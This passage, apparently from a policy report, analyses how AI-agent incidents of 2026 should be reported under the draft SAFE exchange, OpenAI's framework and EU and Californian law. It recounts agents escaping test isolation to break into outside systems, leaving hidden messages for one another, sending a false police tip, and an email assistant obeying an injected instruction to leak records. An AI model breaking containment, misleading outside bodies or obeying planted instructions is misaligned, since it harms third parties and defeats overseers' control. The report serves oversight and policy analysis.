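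AI systems that read reports create another risk. If the company attached the EchoLeak email as evidence and the recipient used an AI agent to sort reports, the agent might obey the email's instructions. Recipients could reduce this risk by storing malicious text separately, where only people and isolated tools can open it.

### Logs that expire too soon

An organization can fill in these fields only if it has kept the records. The EU's AI Act requires logs for certain AI systems to be kept for at least six months, but it does not specify fields for tool calls, memory writes or delegation. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that six months may be too short for an attack that builds up gradually, and Anthropic took longer than that to find Claude's January break-in.

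StandICT.eu's *AI system logging* lists ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on recording events in AI systems, as a final draft. The standard could give vendors a common format for logs, but each organisation would still have to decide how long to keep them. Keeping all logs forever would be expensive and would conflict with privacy rules that bar organisations from holding more personal data than they need.

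A baseline could set different retention periods for different records. Full transcripts might expire after a year, while a much smaller log of memory changes, permissions and payments is kept for longer. The record of where a memory entry came from could be kept for as long as the assistant can use that entry. If the accountancy firm's assistant can still use the account number it saved on that Monday, the firm should still be able to find out which email the number came from.

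## Can companies bind themselves to report to one another?

A company can keep complete records of what its AI agents did and never show them to outsiders. In August 2026 the Open Secure AI Alliance, a coalition of technology companies, drafted the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), a proposed set of rules under which members would promise to share such records after an incident. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) describes a confidential channel for reporting incidents and near misses, and a joint analysis of the reports to find recurring failures.

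Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Red Hat led the drafting. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so at least one drafter knew what a victim needs. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined the alliance when the draft appeared, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026). Agents from all three companies broke into outside systems in 2026. OpenAI made a separate promise in September, and the leading developers also have a private arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum.

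### Events that members would report

Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* lists three kinds of incident that SAFE members would agree to report. In each, an AI system does one of the following:

- accesses or exploits a third party's system without authorisation
- breaches confidential information
- keeps probing a live target after its operator suspects that the activity is unauthorised

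Members would also report certain near misses. The accountancy firm's leak would qualify under the second item, even though an attacker's hidden instruction caused it.

Under the draft, "Intent does not determine whether an event is reportable." The operator would have to report an incident even if the model had believed that its target was simulated. Gemini's entry into three real companies would therefore be reportable under SAFE, even though it may not have been a control incident under the federal definition, and the explanation could follow later.

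The third item on the list is weaker because it depends on the operator suspecting a problem. An operator that doesn't monitor its agents would have little reason to suspect one, so a week of failed attacks on someone else's website could go unreported. A baseline could instead count the first attempt to exploit a live system as a near miss.

Some of the milder cases of 2026 might also fall outside the list. Claude sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police through a form that anyone can use, so it was arguably authorised to do so, and it revealed nothing confidential. The visa applications raise the same doubt. Adding an item for agents that submit false or unrequested information to outside organisations would cover both cases.

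### The agent's flight recorder

SAFE's drafters modelled it on NASA's confidential reporting system for aviation. Justin Boitano, a vice president at Nvidia, extended the comparison when he spoke to Axios, likening a flight recorder to the harness, the software around a model that gives it tools and carries out its actions. Everything the agent does passes through the harness, so outside experts could use its records to find out what went wrong.

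Alliance members would preserve a complete timeline and other evidence, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). The evidence could include prompts, tool calls, logs, configurations, credentials, the versions of the model and its safeguards, and any approvals that people gave. Some companies already process records on this scale. Uber runs a system that reconstructs the chain of an agent's actions on more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, and it gave parts of that system to the alliance.

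A recorder of this kind is better at showing what an agent did than why. Investigators often look for the agent's reasons in the model's "chain of thought", the steps it writes out in ordinary language before acting. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluations of its Astra model showed a substantial decline in how much those steps can reveal about possible misbehaviour. The list of tool calls would still help a victim find out what the agent accessed.

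Reviewers of an incident would examine the model, safeguards, tools, the environment in which the agent ran, monitoring, human operators and suppliers. They would also ask whether a partner had invalidated a control that everyone else assumed was working. Google's case shows why that question matters, since its partner Irregular made the mistake that exposed three companies to Gemini.

To prevent unintended access to real systems, the draft suggests blocking an agent's network connections by default, listing the targets it may attack, having its isolation independently checked, and stopping it automatically when its permitted scope is uncertain. None of these would be enough alone. If Irregular had listed its made-up company as a permitted target, that might have led Gemini straight to the real domain of the same name, though blocking internet access by default would have stopped it.

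SAFE might also publish tests, detection rules and model configurations for anyone to reuse, but somebody would have to check them. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the market research firm IDC, asked about the alliance's open-source tools in general, "how do you validate that?" If a hundred companies copied a faulty detection rule, they could all miss the same attacks.

### Deadlines from the first warning to day 90

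The draft timetable has five steps. Suppose the vendor of the accountancy firm's assistant discovers the leak on Monday 2 November 2026, and every deadline runs from discovery.

| Step | Deadline | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn the affected organisation | As soon as possible | 2 November |
| Warn customers whose data has credibly been exposed | 72 hours | 5 November |
| Send SAFE a confidential first report | Four business days | 6 November |
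| Publish preliminary findings, where appropriate | 30 days | 2 December |
| Give an update on repairs | 90 days | 31 January 2027 |

Unlike the federal practices, which place reporting after recovery, the timetable puts the victim first.

A duty to report "as soon as possible" is harder to enforce than a fixed deadline. Anthropic waited four days, from a Thursday to a Monday, before notifying the organisations whose systems Claude had broken into. The company could reasonably have needed that time to identify them, or it could have known who they were and let the weekend pass. A limit of 24 hours from identifying the victim would allow the first kind of delay but not the second.

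The draft makes the publication deadline "subject to security, legal and investigative constraints", according to Cybersecurity Dive, and a company's lawyers could find such a constraint in almost any serious incident. The rules could at least require a member that wants more time to tell SAFE why and name a new date.

Even without being a member, OpenAI would have met most of this timetable in the Hugging Face case if the timetable had started when OpenAI linked its agents to the breach. Anthropic found its fourth incident in August and published it on 9 September, so it would have met the 30-day deadline only if it found the incident on or after 10 August. These deadlines would not have shortened the longer delays before developers noticed their agents' break-ins.

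### A neutral home for the alliance

The alliance began as Nvidia's project on 27 July with about two dozen members, and had more than 120 a week later. Members include Microsoft, Amazon, Intel, Visa and the French AI developer Mistral. Nvidia's role was awkward for confidential reporting of failures because it sells chips to AI developers and also publishes its own models. A developer that filed a report might have been disclosing its failures to a company that was both its supplier and its rival.

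On 2 September the alliance moved to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects on which competitors work together. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, welcomed the move and asked why Nvidia had not made it in the first place. SAFE's draft has a similar principle, that no vendor or part of the industry should control its findings. Government agencies could take part only as "non-controlling observers".

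Progress on SAFE itself had been slower. In early September, the Open Secure AI Alliance's web page *AI security has to be built in the open* still listed it as a request for comments, so no company had yet taken on the duties in the draft.

A neutral host also does not resolve Anthropic's objection. The Stack reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, declined to join because he was concerned that people could turn open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, into weapons. He wanted mandatory safety testing for all models instead. The alliance's website describes open models and weights as "foundational to secure AI". A laboratory that disagrees would be endorsing the other side of a policy dispute by joining to exchange incident reports.

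The exchange can be separated from the alliance. SAFE's processes are meant to apply equally to open and proprietary systems, and the dispute over open weights has little bearing on how fast a developer should warn a company whose systems its agent has broken into. If companies could join the exchange without joining the alliance, Anthropic's stated reason for staying out would no longer apply.

### OpenAI's promise to the public

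OpenAI's own framework followed an embarrassing incident. In early September, the company confirmed that its agents had filled a German wiki, a website that visitors can edit, and said it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such events. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, Reuters had reported that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks earlier and said nothing.

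On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company tracks, investigates and discloses misalignment. It also published six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. Fried and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that the company was also introducing a process for reporting safety issues internally.

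OpenAI's framework starts from the model's behaviour, while SAFE starts from what happened to someone else's systems or data, so they give different results for the same events. The table applies each test to cases from 2026 and to the accountancy firm.

| Event | Reportable under SAFE's draft | Reportable as misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | Yes | Yes |
| Gemini enters three companies that it takes for authorised targets | Yes | Not in Google's view |
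| OpenAI's agents fill a German wiki | Doubtful | Yes |
| Claude sends the police a false tip | Doubtful | Probably |
| The accountancy assistant obeys an attacker's hidden instruction and leaks tax records | Yes | Probably not |

A baseline needs both tests. Victims care that a model entered their systems, whatever its reasons. Other developers can learn from the wiki even if its owners suffered no break-in, because agents that find somewhere outside to write can leave messages there for one another. The agents in the Hugging Face case left each other messages inside OpenAI's network.

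A promise to the public has the advantage that anyone can read the result. Readers can judge the six reports, but they cannot tell how many other events OpenAI considered and left out. For example, OpenAI had already told Australia about the Medicare portal when it published the framework, but the public did not learn of that case for another eight days. OpenAI may have had good reasons to wait, such as the victim's own investigation. It could still have published a running total of incidents under investigation, without names, so that readers knew more were coming.

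Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog group, told Fortune that "voluntary disclosure has its limits" and that lawmakers should expand existing transparency laws. OpenAI wrote its framework alone and can rewrite it alone, whereas a member of SAFE would at least have to persuade other members before its duties changed.

### Sharing inside the Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not belong to SAFE. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier models. If one member finds a jailbreak that probably works on its rivals' models, it can warn them privately before the method spreads.

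That suits flaws that several developers share, but it does little for the victims of an agent's break-in, because the Forum is for companies that develop frontier models. Neither Hugging Face nor Services Australia, the agency that runs the Medicare portal, would have received a warning through it. Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, but they could hardly pass a rival's confidential report from one to the other.

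| | SAFE | OpenAI's framework | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the promise | Any member of the exchange | OpenAI | Member companies |
| What it covers | Break-ins, leaks and some near misses | Misaligned behaviour by OpenAI's models | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities |
| Who receives the information | Victims, SAFE and eventually the public | The public | Other members |
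| Status | Draft, open for comment in September 2026 | In use since September 2026 | Signed in 2025 |
| What an outsider can check | Published findings, once there are any | Published reports | Very little |

### Who would notice a missing report?

SAFE's staff could easily check whether a report arrived within four business days and contained the required evidence, but they would find it much harder to detect an incident that nobody reported. Some victims would discover incidents themselves. Hugging Face discovered the July intrusion, so as a member of the exchange it could have asked why no developer had come forward. But a small company with poor logs might never know that an agent had been inside its database.

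Near misses are harder still, because usually only the operator knows about them, but they may be the most valuable reports. In *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026), Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that when an agent probes a boundary and fails, the incident "never gets published", although other organisations with similar systems need to know about it. Krell adds that existing disclosure channels do not suit these events, since there may be no patch to issue and no vulnerability to assign a number to.

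An outside auditor could close part of the gap by searching a sample of each member's agent transcripts once a year for reportable events and comparing what it found with the reports on file. The auditor would do better to start with transcripts in which an agent reached the internet or tripped an alarm than to draw them at random. If one transcript in 1,000 contained a reportable event, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about ten. But Anthropic found only four break-ins in roughly 481 million transcripts, and a random sample of that size would almost certainly have contained none of them.

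Members caught failing to report on time also have to face some consequence. The Linux Foundation presents SAFE as a scheme for learning, not for blame or enforcement, and a heavy penalty for late reports could deter companies from joining. A milder penalty would be to suspend the member publicly, much as the CVE Program can revoke a numbering authority's status. Suspension would only matter to companies if they valued membership, for example because customers asked for it.

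### Lawsuits, reputations and free riders

SAFE gives no legal safe harbour to a company that reports, and TinyFish, which makes AI agents, argues that this undermines the whole plan. According to the draft, "regulators and affected parties retain their legal rights." A victim's lawyer could therefore demand the prompts, traces and logs that a member had preserved for SAFE, and use them in court.

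The objection is sound for only part of the evidence. A company that expects a lawsuit generally has to preserve relevant records anyway, and a court may punish it for deleting them. Reporting adds legal exposure when it covers near misses, where nobody is threatening to sue, and when it includes the frank analysis that a good report contains. If an engineer writes "we ignored this alert twice", the admission helps every other member, but a plaintiff could also use it as evidence.

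The drafters could not remove the risk that a report would lead to legal action, because a private alliance cannot cancel the rights of a regulator or of a stranger whose server an AI agent has entered. It could ask members not to sue one another over what they learn from reports, but most potential claimants would not be members. Taking away victims' right to compensation would also leave them to bear the loss while others learned from it. Confidentiality rules can reduce the risk, but wider protection would need legislation.

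Reputation has a similar effect. A company that searches its records thoroughly and reports ten incidents may look worse than a rival that searches badly and reports one. Publishing how many agent sessions each company searched would make the comparison fairer.

Even a company that doesn't fear lawsuits has a reason to let others do the reporting. Suppose writing up an incident costs it £50,000 in staff and legal time, and the lessons save each of 119 other members £2,000. The other members save £238,000 in total, but the reporting company gains nothing from the report because it already knew what had happened. Each member does best if the others report and it keeps quiet. Companies outside SAFE could free-ride even more easily, because they could use, for free, any tests and rules it published.

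SAFE could reward contributors with early access to its analysis, or let only reporting members see detailed evidence. But it should not treat warnings as a reward, because a company whose passwords have been stolen by an agent needs to be told even if it has never filed a report.

### Would competition law stand in the way?

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to fix prices or restrict output, and exchanges of sensitive information can help prove such an agreement. On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that public support by the companies' leaders for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

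The suit concerns the pace of development, which is closer to a restriction of output than an incident report is. A warning that an agent has escaped from a test through a particular flaw gives rivals no guidance on what to charge or how much to sell. In 2014, the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that a comparable exchange, properly designed sharing of information on cyber threats, was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns.

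But reports about AI agents can contain more commercially sensitive facts than a list of malicious web addresses. A full report on the unreleased prototype that took part in the Hugging Face attack, including its version, abilities and test schedule, could have shown competitors what OpenAI planned to sell next. Joint recommendations carry a different risk. If SAFE advised every member to suspend a type of test until new controls were ready, a plaintiff could call that an agreement to slow down.

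Sensible design would reduce both risks. Independent staff could hold the full reports and pass on only the technical lessons, without the names of unreleased models. Recommendations could describe the controls a test needs, and each company could decide whether and when to run it.

Companies disagree about whether they need an antitrust waiver to discuss safety. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow one, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, published antitrust experts' answers to the question in *AI & Antitrust*. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

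Guidance would be quicker to obtain, easier to correct and less likely to protect a real cartel. But a regulator's guidance only indicates when the regulator will act. It does not stop lawsuits by private plaintiffs, such as the subscribers who brought the September suit. The best guidance would therefore be specific enough for a judge to find it persuasive. It could state, for example, that companies may exchange facts about past incidents and near misses, but not release dates or plans for future models.

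### Ordinary threat sharing, or something new?

Nvidia expects companies to take part despite these risks, because security teams already share information about threats. Julien Soriano, its deputy chief information security officer, told Axios that there had been "very little pushback" and that people wanted to share. Nvidia's *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency* calls open sharing among trusted partners a "force multiplier" for defence.

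The habit exists, and it should help with attacks on AI systems. If a criminal sends malicious emails to one company's assistant, that company loses little by warning the others, because it is the victim and is reporting somebody else's crime.

A developer whose agent has broken into another company is in the opposite position. Its report describes its own mistake, identifies a company that might bring a claim against it and may reveal an unreleased product. Most of the companies that told Nvidia they wanted to share had few such mistakes to disclose, so the enthusiasm of a bank or a firewall maker is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would do.

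*AI Security Priorities* (2026) proposes a dedicated body for sharing information about AI security. In July 2025, the US government's AI Action Plan had called for a similar body, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center under the Department of Homeland Security. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have centres like this, which collect warnings from members and pass them on, often without naming the source.

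A dedicated body could take reports from members of both the alliance and the Forum without asking them to take a position on open-weight models. But if a government department led it, companies that fear regulators might be deterred from reporting, and foreign victims might not trust it to put their interests before those of American developers. An independent non-profit could hold the reports instead, with governments as observers, as in SAFE's draft. It should not depend on funding from the few laboratories with the most to report, because any one of them could then threaten to leave over an unwelcome finding.

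## What must be reported by law, and did the 2026 incidents qualify?

By December 2026, the EU and California required AI developers to report some incidents to a government authority, and New York and Illinois were due to follow in January 2027. Most of these rules cover only incidents that kill or injure people or do very serious damage, and nobody has shown that the 2026 break-ins did either. OpenAI probably had to report the Hugging Face breach in Europe but not in California. Most of the other cases are even harder to fit into either law.

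The table sets out the main rules. A dash marks information that is not established.

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers the duty | Deadline | Recipient | Near misses | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (mostly from December 2027) | Vendors of high-risk systems | Serious incident | 15 days, or 10 after a death, or 2 for critical infrastructure and widespread infringements | National authority, or in some cases the EU's AI Office | No | No |
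| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incident | Without undue delay | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No | No |
| EU Code of Practice, Commitment 9 | Developers that signed it | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | AI Office | Developers use them internally but need not report them | No |
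| California, SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services, or an authority such as the police if danger is imminent | Only some deception by a model | Yearly anonymised summary |
| New York, RAISE Act (from 2027) | Large frontier developers | Almost the same as California | 72 hours | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Almost the same as California | – |
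| Illinois, SB 315 (from 2027) | Frontier developers | Almost the same as California | 72 hours | – | Almost the same as California | – |
| White House demand, October 2026 | AI developers | Incidents like the visa applications | Immediately | – | – | – |
| China, cybersecurity reporting rules | Operators of the affected network | Cybersecurity incident above a set severity | 1 to 4 hours for most operators | Internet regulator, sector regulator or police | No | No |

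The European and Californian rules send reports to governments. None of them requires a developer to warn the organisation whose systems its agent entered.

### High-risk systems and Article 73

The EU's AI Act has one definition of a "serious incident", which all its reporting duties share. An AI system must malfunction, or be involved in an incident, in a way that leads directly or indirectly to one of these outcomes:

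- someone's death, or serious harm to their health
- disruption of critical infrastructure that is both serious and irreversible
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. For example, the Act sets no euro amount at which harm to property becomes serious.

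Article 73 applies to vendors of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Under the wording in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73 Reporting of Serious Incidents*, the vendor must report to the authority of the country where the incident happened as soon as it has established that its system probably played a part. The latest it can report is 15 days after the vendor, or in some cases the deployer, became aware of the incident. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* puts the maximum fine for failing to report at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The vendor may send an incomplete report first and add to it later. The European Commission's *Article 73*, the official text with the amendments of July 2026, also requires some reports to go to the AI Office, the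 Commission department that supervises general-purpose models.

Suppose the accountancy firm buys a tool that ranks job applicants, and the tool marks down anyone who has taken maternity leave. If this breaches EU equality law, the firm, as deployer, would have to tell the vendor immediately, and then the authority. The vendor would have up to 15 days to make its own report. A leak of tax records by the firm's email assistant would not normally fall under Article 73, because summarising email is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses.

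Even the applicant-ranking case would not yet trigger a report. The duties for the high-risk uses listed in the Act were due to start in August 2026, but a regulation adopted that summer postponed them to 2 December 2027 (Hennis, 2026, *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*). Until then, the firm and its vendor have no duty under the AI Act to report what the tool did. If the tool runs on a large developer's model, the AI Office might still hear about the incident from that developer, but only if the developer found out and judged it serious.

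The postponement made no difference to the break-ins of 2026. An agent that hunts for security flaws is not on the high-risk list either.

### The most capable models and Article 55

Article 55 has applied to the largest AI developers throughout. It covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" information about serious incidents and possible remedies, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The Commission has published a template for these reports.

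"Undue delay" could mean a day or a month. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, replaced it with fixed deadlines for developers that sign up. Under Commitment 9 of the Code, the time allowed for a first report depends on the type of harm:

| Harm | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
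| Serious cybersecurity breach, including cyberattacks and theft of a model's weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights duties | 15 days |

The deadline runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer must report even if it cannot yet prove that its model caused the harm, as long as the link is reasonably likely. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), the developer then sends an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. The reports cover the timeline, the harm, the chain of events, the model's role in them and the root cause.

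The second row of the table goes beyond the Act, whose four outcomes do not mention cybersecurity. The Code is voluntary, so a developer that has not signed could argue that a break-in is reportable only if it also caused one of those outcomes. Meta, for example, declined to sign in July 2025.

The Code also covers near misses, which the Act does not. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, found that the Code mentions them in three places. A near miss can require a developer to reassess its safety framework or update its documentation on a model, and developers draw on near misses when they identify risks. A developer that follows the Code therefore has to notice its near misses but does not have to disclose them.

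### Was the Hugging Face breach a serious incident?

OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, so the dispute is over whether it was required to. Article 55 applies only if the incident involves a model that the Act covers, and one of the two models in OpenAI's test was an unreleased prototype.

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese news site, argues that this leaves a gap. The duties to test a model, secure it and report its serious incidents apply only once the developer places it on the market, but the models that escaped in 2026 were often in internal tests. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, raised the same concern about the prototype.

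The gap may be narrower than it looks. The other model in the test was GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI was already selling it in Europe, the exemption for unreleased models would not cover that model's part in the attack. The Act also excludes "testing in real world conditions" from its research exemption, and a regulator could argue that the test met this description once the agents got out. But the Act describes real-world testing as something a developer sets out to do to gather data, and OpenAI had meant to keep its agents isolated.

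The breach then has to match one of the four outcomes. Nobody is known to have died or been hurt. Hugging Face contained the attack, so any disruption was reversible. A platform for sharing models is also not obviously critical infrastructure.

The incidents came closer to the other two outcomes. The agents took credentials and downloaded private code, and Hugging Face spent time and money responding. It is unclear whether copying a company's files does serious harm to its property when the company still has the originals. If some of the data identified people, the breach might also have involved duties under data protection law, which protects a fundamental right. But the datasets the agents reached seem mostly to have been test material, so this argument depends largely on the credentials.

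The duty to report is much clearer under the Code, which OpenAI signed in 2025. An attack that ran code on 41 parts of another company's production system is hard to call anything but a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI connected its agents to the breach on 20 July, so its first report would be due by 25 July.

It is not public whether OpenAI met that deadline. In early September the Commission confirmed that it had received a serious incident report from OpenAI, but Hennis notes that neither side said when it was sent. Hennis took the report to be about the German wiki that OpenAI's agents had filled with messages, but Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI notified the AI Office of the Hugging Face breach and not of the wiki. Euractiv's version is more likely to be right, because other accounts also describe a report on Hugging Face and the wiki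 is hard to fit into the definition of a serious incident.

Legal commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act required the breach to be reported. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026), a Lawfare article, argues that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says the definition arguably does not cover the breach, because the breach caused none of the four outcomes. It adds that the Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding.

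Herbosch's conclusion seems the better one in OpenAI's case, because OpenAI had accepted the Code's wider list and its regulator reads the Act the same way. His warning about later cases is also sound. A developer that never signed the Code might find that its unreleased agent had entered a shop's server, read some sales figures and left. The developer could argue that the Act does not cover the model, and that even if it did, nobody suffered serious harm.

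### California's higher threshold

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. The model does not have to be on sale, so OpenAI's prototype could count if OpenAI used that much computing power to train it. But the harm has to be much worse than in Europe. The law lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

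| Kind of incident | The Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| Someone gains access to, alters or steals a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury | No. The agents attacked another company and nobody is known to have been hurt |
| A "catastrophic risk" comes about and causes harm | No. The damage was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury | No. OpenAI lost control of its agents, but without any known injury |
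| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. One way a model could cause such harm is by carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. OpenAI's agents carried out such an attack, but the damage would have had to reach that scale to qualify. An AI agent could cause $900 million in losses at a bank without creating a reportable incident of this kind.

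The fourth kind is the only one that requires no actual harm, and it is the closest the law comes to covering near misses. OpenAI's agents had got around their isolation and left one another messages inside the company's network. The test was meant to measure hacking, so it was probably not "designed to provoke" deception of OpenAI. But an agent can evade a control without deceiving the people who run it. Altering its logs to hide the escape, for example, would be deception, but escaping through a gap left open would not necessarily be. The state would also have to show that the episode revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

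On this reading, OpenAI had no clear duty to report the breach to California. Fischer and Presta go further, writing that no breakout so far has clearly met the standard in SB 53 or in the two laws that take effect in 2027. If the breach had been a critical safety incident, the 15-day deadline for reporting it would have been 4 August, counting from 20 July. The 24-hour deadline would not have applied, because nobody was in imminent danger.

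New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 cut the deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of a reportable incident. OpenAI therefore probably would not have had to file a report even if both laws had been in force in July.

A developer in California can still face legal action over an incident it did not have to report, because SB 53 also requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a violation. Dempsey reports in *AI security incidents accelerate global regulatory response* that Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach in early September and served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September. Bonta said the investigation covered "incidents", in the plural, and spoke of monitoring the industry's compliance with California law in general.

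Other states have relied on older laws. On 3 August, 15 state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records of the breach, because it might have violated consumer protection and data privacy laws. Alabama's attorney general followed with a subpoena on 20 August.

### How the other incidents compare

The next table applies the same definitions to other cases from 2026. It gives the most natural reading of the known facts, but a regulator with access to the logs could disagree. The last column lists only formal incident reports to the AI Office.

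| Case | Serious incident under the AI Act's four outcomes | Serious cybersecurity breach under the Code | Critical safety incident in California | Formal report to the AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | Arguable | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Anthropic, a company's database | Arguable | Probably | No | – |
| Google, three companies | Doubtful | Probably | No | – |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | Doubtful | Possibly | No | – |
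| OpenAI, RubyGems | Doubtful | Disputed | No | No |
| OpenAI, German wiki | No | Doubtful | No | No |
| Anthropic, visa applications and police tip | Doubtful | No | No | – |

RubyGems is a public registry of software written in the Ruby programming language. In September, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to fetch public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit anything. A Commission spokesperson told Euractiv that the AI Office knew about the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but had received no formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting its duty to report fairly narrowly.

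A narrow reading is easy to defend here. If OpenAI's account is right, the agents did what any visitor to the registry can do. If the researchers are right, the agents attempted an attack but are not known to have succeeded. That would be a near miss, which neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to report. The AI Office would need the agents' transcripts, which OpenAI holds, to determine which account is right.

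The police tip and visa applications show a different weakness. Both gave false information to a public body, and neither required a break-in or caused known physical harm. An agent that filed 20,000 false applications might disrupt a visa service for weeks. The law could still treat this as less than a serious incident if officials eventually cleared the backlog, because the disruption would be reversible.

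A baseline with these statutory thresholds would therefore miss most of the 2026 incidents. The Code's category for cybersecurity breaches would cover more of them than any other rule in force.

### Has the EU opened an investigation?

The AI Office gained the power to investigate and fine developers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026, less than two weeks after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. According to Huxiu, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen confirmed on 29 August that the office had sent its first requests for information, and more than 30 developers received one. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. On security, the office asks whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

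OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays Euronews reporting. The Commission also wanted to know whether the break-ins had affected any organisations based in the EU.

Accounts differ on whether this was an investigation. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) stated that the EU "is investigating" both companies, and at the end of November Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. But on 4 December a Reuters report, which Cyprus News Agency carried as *Στο μικροσκόπιο ερευνών Κομισιόν οι Anthropic και OpenAI* (2026), said the companies were expected to face investigations.

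The later account is more precise. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings to open in December or January. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. So the Commission had been asking questions for months, which many people would call investigating, but had not opened formal proceedings by early December.

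The Commission can still fine a developer that supplies incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in response to a formal request, as it can for breaking the Act's other rules on general-purpose models. The maximum is again 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

If proceedings open, they may concern risk assessment rather than late reporting. Stanciuc reports that Bloomberg's sources think the break-ins could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 offers some support for this, because it requires developers to assess systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. Lawyers have replied that the research exemption covers the tests. If they are right, a developer would have to report a break-in by a model on sale but not the same break-in by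 a more powerful model it had not yet released.

### The US federal reporting process

No US federal law clearly requires a company to report that its AI agent has escaped, according to Fischer and Presta. In October 2026 the White House demanded immediate disclosure, then assigned an official to design a process for it.

Although the demand was described as "not optional", it was not a statute. A company that ignored it would risk its relations with the government, and possibly its federal contracts, but would not break a reporting law with a defined offence and a fine. The demand also left out details that a company's lawyers would look for, such as which events count, whom to contact, what the report must contain and whether other agencies may use it against the company.

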